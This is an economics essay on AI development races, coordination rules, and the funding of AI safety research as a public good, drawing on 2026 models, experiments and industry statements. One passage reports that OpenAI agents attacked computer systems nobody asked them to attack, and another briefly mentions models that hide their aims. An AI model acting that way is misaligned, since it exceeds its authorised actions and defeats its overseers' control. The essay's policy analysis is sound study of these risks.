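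In Gan's model, three laboratories each divide their computing power between making AI models more capable, serving customers and safety research, which gets a fixed 5%. The danger grows as AI models become more capable and as they improve faster, but shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds to it.

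A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win it. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

Suppose one of the three laboratories considers arriving a month later than the others. Its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a loss of one twentieth. Because the prize makes up half of its expected payoff, this would lower that payoff by 2.5%. Receiving everything a month later would lower it by another 0.25%.

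Suppose that a month's delay by all three would raise their chance of survival by 6%, say from 50% to 53%. A delay by one laboratory would raise it by only 2%. That laboratory would lose 2.75% and gain 2%, so it won't wait. Its two rivals would also gain 2% each, but it gets nothing for that. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

A laboratory deciding on its own therefore accepts another month's delay only if the same delay by all three would raise their chance of survival by at least about 8.3%. Under a common rule, nobody's odds of winning would change, and each laboratory would lose only 0.25% from the extra month. The best rule for the group would delay them until another month raised their chance of survival by less than 0.25%.

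| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule comes close to stopping capability research, but computing power doubles every six months in the model. By month 69, 0.06% of a laboratory's computing power would be more than all it had at the start. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

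### How much is due to the prize?

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Gan divides this reduction between the contest for the prize and the hazard externality by removing them one at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

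The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger will race for a third of the reward it would otherwise need, however large that reward is. No single percentage is therefore the correct share to attribute to the contest, though in Gan's main case laboratories race at full speed only when both forces are present.

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories are judgments about a scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the effect of speed on the prize to produce that split. The 18 months is therefore an input, and only the 69 months is a result. The large share attributed to the contest also follows partly from this method. Waiting costs and the externality could justify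 only a small part of the assumed speed, so the method attributes the rest to the contest.

A lower estimate of the danger changes the split. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the reduction if Gan removes it first, 20% if Gan removes it second, and 44% on average. If racing carries less than about a 12% chance, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median chances of 5% to 10%. These should be lower than Gan's because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

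Gan's common rule is also not the best rule for society. It maximises what the laboratories expect to earn, so it leaves out the deaths a catastrophe would cause and the benefits of faster progress, such as earlier cures. Counting the deaths would favour an even slower pace, while counting the benefits would favour a faster one.

### More competitors, shared findings and a laboratory that slows alone

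Adding competitors makes the race faster in Gan's model, because each one is another rival from whom a fast laboratory can take the prize. Going from two laboratories to four raises the share of computing power they devote to capability from 11% to 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. As Gan summarises their work, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed. Gan instead assumes that each new laboratory has its own computing power, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare. In both analyses, though, breaking up a leading AI company could make the race more dangerous. In the market that Tsoy studied, where customers pay for safer models, more competition often had the opposite effect.

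If every laboratory immediately published every capability finding, the race would slow as much as it does under a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also move all three forward together. One that did less would give up a third of a month's progress and avoid a third of a month's danger, the same trade-off the whole group faces under a common rule. Free riding usually leads to too little research, but here the group wants less capability research.

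Gan lists reasons why real open-source releases fall short of this. They come out after a delay, which gives the publisher a head start. Companies keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The model also covers only the danger that developers lose control of AI, so it leaves out the risk that criminals might use the published findings.

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule binding all three would. If one laboratory cut its capability research to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of the one the rule would achieve.

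### Rivals who can watch and respond

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a speed once and keep to it. Real companies can see at least some of what their rivals do and change course, which may let them cooperate without a rule.

Suppose two laboratories would earn $100 billion each if both paced themselves. If only one races, it earns $150 billion and the other earns $50 billion. If both race, they again earn $100 billion each. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing depends on the most advanced model, so it is the same whether one laboratory races or both do. The table shows each laboratory's expected earnings.

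| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Race while the rival paces | Both pace | Both race | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $120bn | $100bn | $80bn | $40bn |
| 50% | $75bn | $100bn | $50bn | $25bn |

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with $80 billion each instead of the $100 billion they would get if both held back. At 50%, each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but will race if it expects the other to race, since $50 billion is better than $25 billion.

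In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model where two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves. If it is high enough, they don't race forever, because a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability can.

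Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* finds that when firms cannot restart after stopping, and news of a stop reaches the rival too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain.

If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both race until disaster. If the firms trust each other somewhat more, better monitoring can at first do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

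In Armstrong's model, teams were more dangerous when they could see each other, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms are usually safer. This is because Armstrong's teams decide only once, so they can use the information only to work out how many precautions to drop. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. Outside evaluators inside AI companies could therefore reassure rivals as well as customers. But, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's evidence, the same details could also help rivals move faster.

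### An experiment with pairs of players

These models assume that companies calculate their best response to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. In each round, two players chose between "Safe" development, which moved them one step forward, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

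Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A separate test of each player's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. Many players chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%.

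Further analysis of 338 players suggested that they were responding to each other. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which raised the odds by about 80%. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence on this is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant and depended on controlling for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern weakened or reversed.

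Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, so other researchers need to repeat them. Every group raced under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The experiment also didn't include an externality, because an Unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk.

The results still resemble those of the contribution experiments, in which about half the players gave more if others did. If company leaders also respond more to rivals than to the size of the danger, alarming evidence alone may slow them less than Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case suggests, and seeing a rival slow down could affect them more than the evidence does.

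### Calls to slow down in 2026

In its Charter, OpenAI had already expressed concern about a race late in AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this passage and warns that such public statements come from private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

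In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wanted companies to admit outside evaluators. He also wanted democratic countries to set common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators, the one step that a company can take alone.

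Anthropic's broader strategy is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can show that responsible practices are possible and use market forces to spread them. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this.

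Competition could spread safety practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see. OpenAI followed Anthropic in hosting outside evaluators, although OpenAI had also made commitments to the White House by then, so competition may not have been the only reason. Trout expects fierce competition to make developers spend considerably on guarding against many kinds of accident, but argues that they neglect research into the worst ones.

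A race to the top does less to slow development. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In Gan's terms, a reputation for safety may improve a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, but arriving early still improves that chance.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the company's security and the model's behaviour. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With Gan's numbers, falling six weeks behind two level rivals would reduce a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%.

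Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but one day's trading can't show how much they thought it cost. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports rumours from the preceding weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

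Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Nolan notes that Anthropic itself will try waiting only 14 days. The race models predict this gap, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but not if the law makes them wait too.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company committed to having internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although its text suggests that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law.

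It also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the race stays as fast as before. Its audits could still make the race safer by leading companies to put more into safety. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories would respond to the lower danger by using all their remaining computing power for capability. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

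Peltzman expected drivers in safer cars to respond in a similar way, on a smaller scale. As with seat belts, the response offsets only part of the benefit. Gan doesn't account for how well the audits would work, and an audit that caught a dangerous model before its release could do a lot of good even if nobody slowed down.

### Is the real problem ignorance?

Some people doubt that a shared danger creates an externality. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for philanthropists, compares AI companies with chemical firms that pollute rivers. Matthew Barnett objected to this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that if AI could kill everyone, its developers would die too, so it is unclear that rational and well-informed developers would have any reason to race. He thought the main problem was that nobody can easily predict the effects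 of AI. If he is right, investigating those effects would be a more suitable response than a tax, which is meant to correct an externality.

The laboratories in Gan's model know exactly how dangerous the race is and would lose everything in a catastrophe, yet they race. In the example with two laboratories, one that expects its rival to race earns twice as much by racing as by pacing, whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 50%. The danger doesn't affect the comparison because the rival creates it anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument about a winner-take-all race.

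Barnett's argument is stronger when the danger is high and everybody knows it. The two laboratories can then hold back if they trust each other, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms must eventually hold back. Ignorance matters most when the danger is between low and high. If the true chance of catastrophe is 50% but one laboratory believes it is 20%, that laboratory will race, and the other will race because it expects this. Better evidence could stop both, so investigating the danger and limiting speed complement each other.

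A laboratory that shares the danger still bears only part of the loss. At $7 million a life, eight billion lives are worth $56,000 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion would itself lose less than a fifty-thousandth of that. Fear for themselves and their families would make its staff more cautious, but they would still have no financial reason to consider everyone else's lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

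### Would governments agree to stop?

A government has more reason than a company to take its citizens' lives into account. Roussel and colleagues argue that halting development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every task, could therefore be in a country's own interest. Critics of a halt usually assume that each country would gain by continuing while the other stopped.

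Suppose two evenly matched countries each value victory at 1, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use. If both hold back, each has a half chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A country that raced alone would almost certainly win if it avoided catastrophe, so racing alone is worth about 0.85 minus 15% of the harm a catastrophe would do. Racing alone is not worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good.

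The full model has four possible outcomes, depending on how large the leader's advantage is and how costly a catastrophe would be. Both countries may race, both may stop, or both may be willing to stop only if each trusts the other. In the fourth, the leader stops out of caution while the country behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Countries tend to be more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, because they can be surer of how valuable a lead would be.

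Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a halt currently look limited, but argue that growing concern about AI is widening them. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In the paper's model, a halt can be rational, but governments would still need a way to check that the other side had stopped.

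Governments may also have the wrong priorities. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2024 that they have little incentive to care about long-term harm to the whole world and strong incentives to push AI forward for their own purposes, so giving them control might not make AI safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends his argument some support, describing governments as increasingly treating AI as economically and strategically important, which makes them reluctant to slow down if other countries do not.

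The same report also finds limited evidence that the alternative, voluntary measures adopted by several leading developers, works over the long term. A government can bind all the companies in its own country, which in Gan's model reduces the chance of catastrophe from 57% to 6%. But the model leaves out foreign laboratories. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are at most six to 12 months behind American ones, so a domestic rule that delayed American companies by several years would leave them behind unless China agreed to a similar delay. One country could more easily impose a delay of a few months on its own.

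### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Others suspect that companies call for a slowdown because they would profit from it. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic."

A common rule could benefit a leading firm. An equal delay for everyone preserves its lead, and compulsory audits cost a small company more in proportion to its revenue. An agreement between rivals to develop new products more slowly also resembles a cartel, which raises profits by restricting what its members produce. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, so it would be surprising if they all opposed it.

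Amodei's plan includes a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would most constrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But the plan's risk assessments and outside testing would be a heavier burden on any smaller rivals the law covered. Anthropic also accepted some disadvantage before any law required it, by delaying its own training and moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security.

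Safety campaigners make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic has pushed the industry to move faster. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself.

A firm's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule would help. Buyers and sellers in Plott's experiment would have done better under a tax even if one of them had proposed it out of self-interest. The risk that a rule will protect incumbents is a reason to limit what it covers. Gan suggests that competition authorities could treat agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. The accord already raises this issue, because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards. Amodei concedes that some coordination on pace is legally difficult without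 government support.

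## AI safety research as a public good

A slower race would give safety researchers more time, but someone would still have to pay for their work. If an AI laboratory finds a better way to tell when a model is lying and publishes it, the method is a public good, and rivals can free ride on it as shipowners did on lighthouses. Other safety work improves the laboratory's own product, so its customers pay for it.

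### Which safety research pays for itself

Training models to follow instructions is clearly profitable, so no laboratory needs a subsidy to research it. Before this training, a language model only continues a piece of text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI had people rank a model's answers, then trained the model to give the kind they ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had not been trained this way. The same method teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

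A laboratory also has a financial reason to guard the files that contain its model, because a thief could pass them to a rival. But it has little financial reason to consider the harm that a criminal might do to strangers with a stolen model, so it will probably spend too little on security. This is mainly an externality rather than a public good, since better security at one laboratory doesn't protect the models at another.

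Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Their findings could help reveal a model that hides its aims. The laboratory that pays for the work benefits somewhat, because understanding a fault helps to fix it, but once it publishes the findings, its rivals get much the same benefit for free.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. They bring in the least money, since most customers have little use for the results and a bad one may force the laboratory to delay a product. But once a good test exists, every developer and government can run it.

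### What the label captures and misses

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the concept applies. Companies and countries may free ride on one another's safety spending, though a powerful country might pay alone if it stood to gain enough, as the United States was ready to do to protect the ozone layer.

The inputs to AI safety fit the definition of a public good less well than safety itself does. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of avoiding AI disasters, but computing power, money and skilled researchers are scarce, and a researcher who joins one laboratory isn't available to another. Governments may also keep safety tools to themselves to protect a technical lead.

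Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a public good could do harm. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that create most of the danger may find it easier to avoid blame. Companies that expect to have to share their findings may also do less research. How much less depends on how much they gain from secrecy. A laboratory gains a lot by keeping a better training method secret, but very little by keeping a test for biological weapons secret.

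### The best effort and the weakest effort

Economists usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount depends on the smallest contribution. For example, if each person on a low-lying island builds the dike along their own land, the weakest dike determines whether everybody floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for the same cure and one success is enough for all.

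The rule greatly affects what people will do voluntarily. In an earlier example, four equal firms each bore a quarter of an industry's expected harm, which was 100 divided by their combined research spending, in millions of dollars. The table keeps those numbers but changes which spending counts.

| Spending that reduces harm | Best for all four firms | What they do without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
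| The total | 10 in all | 5 in all |
| The largest amount | 10 by one firm | 5 by one firm |
| The smallest amount | 5 by each firm | Any equal amount up to 5 each |

Under the best-shot rule, one firm pays for the research and the other three wait for the result. Splitting the work can also waste money. If each firm spent 2.5 on the same question, the harm would be 40, but one firm spending all 10 would reduce the harm to 10.

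Under the weakest-link rule nobody can free ride, because a firm that cuts its safeguards weakens everyone's protection, including its own. But no firm has a reason to spend more than the least careful one. Suppose one of the four bears only 1% of the harm. It will spend 1, the harm will be 100, and the other three will cut their spending to 1 because anything more would be wasted. Those three lose 26 each. If they each spent 5 and together paid the careless firm the extra 4 it needs to reach 5, each would lose 10 plus its share of the 4.

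Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As predicted, people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. But in other weakest-link experiments, most groups had low efficiency even when they had a leader.

A research finding fits the best-shot rule fairly well. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified. One laboratory could make a breakthrough that all the others could use. But nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so some duplication is worthwhile. If four approaches each have an independent 20% chance of success, trying all four gives a 59% chance that at least one succeeds.

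A safeguard that every developer must adopt is closer to the weakest-link rule. Suppose three laboratories have independent risks of 1%, 1% and 20% of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 21.6%. If the two careful laboratories became perfectly safe, that chance would fall only to 20%.

A government could therefore get a useful finding by funding a few good teams, but safeguards require a rule or subsidy that reaches the least careful developer. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" as separate goals.

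### What laboratories, governments and donors spend

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that laboratories report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated, using best-effort labels, that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

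Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filing for its share sale, which Gan (2026) cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If about 60% of that went to research, the share one outside estimate gave for 2025, safety research used roughly $200 million of computing power that quarter, not counting salaries.

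According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years, but it dissolved the team responsible in 2024. That year Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

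Known funding from governments and donors is smaller. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In early 2025 the donor Open Philanthropy planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research within five months.

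The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (that is, more than a thousandfold; Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. The post doesn't list what this total includes. If one company now uses about $200 million of computing power for safety every quarter, the total either left out much of the laboratories' own work or is badly out of date.

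### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats safety spending like any other purchase. People can consume their income now or spend part of it on lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending until another dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the reduction in risk is worth. The main calculation assumes that:

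- without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, in a single event ten years from now;
- spending could remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- an American life is worth $10 million, the figure that US agencies commonly use;
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

With these assumptions, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

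| Assumption | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 0.5%: spend 8.3% of GDP | 2%: spend 23.2% |
| Removable share of the risk | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $5 million: spend 8.3% | $15 million: spend 20.2% |

The best amount to spend depends mostly on the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove. More effective spending doesn't always raise that amount, since less money may then be enough. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best amount to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

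The percentages in this March 2025 version look too high even on the paper's own assumptions. Jones uses a GDP of $85,000 a person, so spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If we count all ten years in the cost, the same formula gives optimal spending of zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk.

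Very large spending can still make sense, because the median AI researcher in the survey Jones cites put the risk at 5% or 10%. But whether it does depends on how much safety a year's GDP would buy, which is a guess because nobody has evidence about spending on that scale.

Much weaker assumptions are enough to justify spending more than today. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Another billion dollars of research is worthwhile for the country if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least one in 3.4 million. For a laboratory worth $1 trillion that counted only its own value, the same spending would be worthwhile only if it lowered that chance by at least one in a thousand.

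### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Safety research needs computing power that a laboratory could use to serve customers or to build stronger models. Gan asks which of these two uses should be cut to free computing power for safety. The model has a single regulated laboratory, which starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. As in Gan's model of the race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

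If the computing power comes from customers, they get less service during the takeoff period, but every new model arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each dangerous level of capability, but the laboratory also spends longer at each level. Customers wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that capability research would have released when it finished.

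The better source depends on how much of that released computing power customers could use. With Gan's numbers, the computing power for safety research should come from customers' share if they could use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's computing power after the takeoff period. If they could use less, they lose little from a delay, so some should come from capability research too.

The answer also changes if the laboratory starts with more than about 64% of its computing power in capability research, because taking a percentage point from such a large share causes less delay. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, and from this Gan concludes that the computing power should be taken from capability research. But the other 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

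Timing matters more than the source in Gan's main case. Each safety plan in the table reduces the service customers receive during the takeoff period by 11.5%, or about two months' worth.

| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout, with the extra taken from customers | 58% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point in capability, with the extra taken from customers | 51% |

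Early safety work does more good because its findings reduce all the danger still to come. It also takes less away from customers, because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them at the start. If the plan can also cut capability research, the chance of catastrophe falls by less than one further percentage point. When the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

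Gan's results depend on assumed figures for the danger and for how quickly safety research reduces it. They also assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a test where it continued, a plan that gave safety a constant share still left a 99% chance of catastrophe. In this model, a regulator holds the laboratory to its schedule, but in Gan's three-way race the laboratories responded to extra safety research by speeding up.

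### Published findings, faster capabilities and wasted money

AI laboratories already give away a good deal of safety research, which might suggest that the market works better than the theory predicts. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used an AI model to judge from their titles which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

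Readers pointed out that the count missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and that laboratories rarely publish the research that improves their best models. The share of publications about safety is therefore a poor measure of the share of research devoted to it. Laboratories can also publish their safety research and still do too little of it. A laboratory loses little by sharing a safety finding and gains if its rivals become safer, so it has good reason to publish. The four firms in the example shared all their research but spent only half the efficient amount on it.

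A more serious objection is that safety research can speed up capabilities, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Test procedures, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are easy to separate from capability research. But research on making models more reliable, or on supervising very advanced ones, may also make them more powerful. In a race, subsidizing such research could increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

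This side effect also makes planning harder. If safety work speeds up capabilities, Gan's laboratory loses less time and its customers lose less service, so a regulator who knew this could require more safety work. A regulator who didn't know could leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. In the same tests, not knowing how productive safety research is raises that chance by at most 0.15 points.

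Public money can also replace private money instead of adding to it. The four firms stop when their combined research reaches $5 million. If the government pays for $3 million of the same research, they cut their own spending to $2 million and the total doesn't change. If it instead pays 75 cents of every dollar they spend, their combined research will reach the efficient $10 million. But the subsidy gives them a reason to describe ordinary product research as safety research, a risk Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing".

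Governments can reduce both problems by funding work that laboratories have little reason to do, such as independent tests for dangerous capabilities. They could also fund large projects. Trout argues that developers do too little safety research partly because much of the cost comes before anyone knows whether the work will succeed.

A reader of the forum post raised a different objection: charities can save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. A billion dollars given to them would save 200,000 people. For a donor who values every life in the world equally, the same money spent on safety research would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by one in 40,000 to do as well. That is a much harder test than one in 3.4 million, though governments don't apply it to road safety or clean air at home.

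Jones ends by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% tax on the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026 would raise $500 million, several times the estimated worldwide spending on safety research in 2024. But the tax would be the same for a chip used to translate menus as for one used to train a dangerous model, just as a tax on bananas would not have targeted the pesticide.
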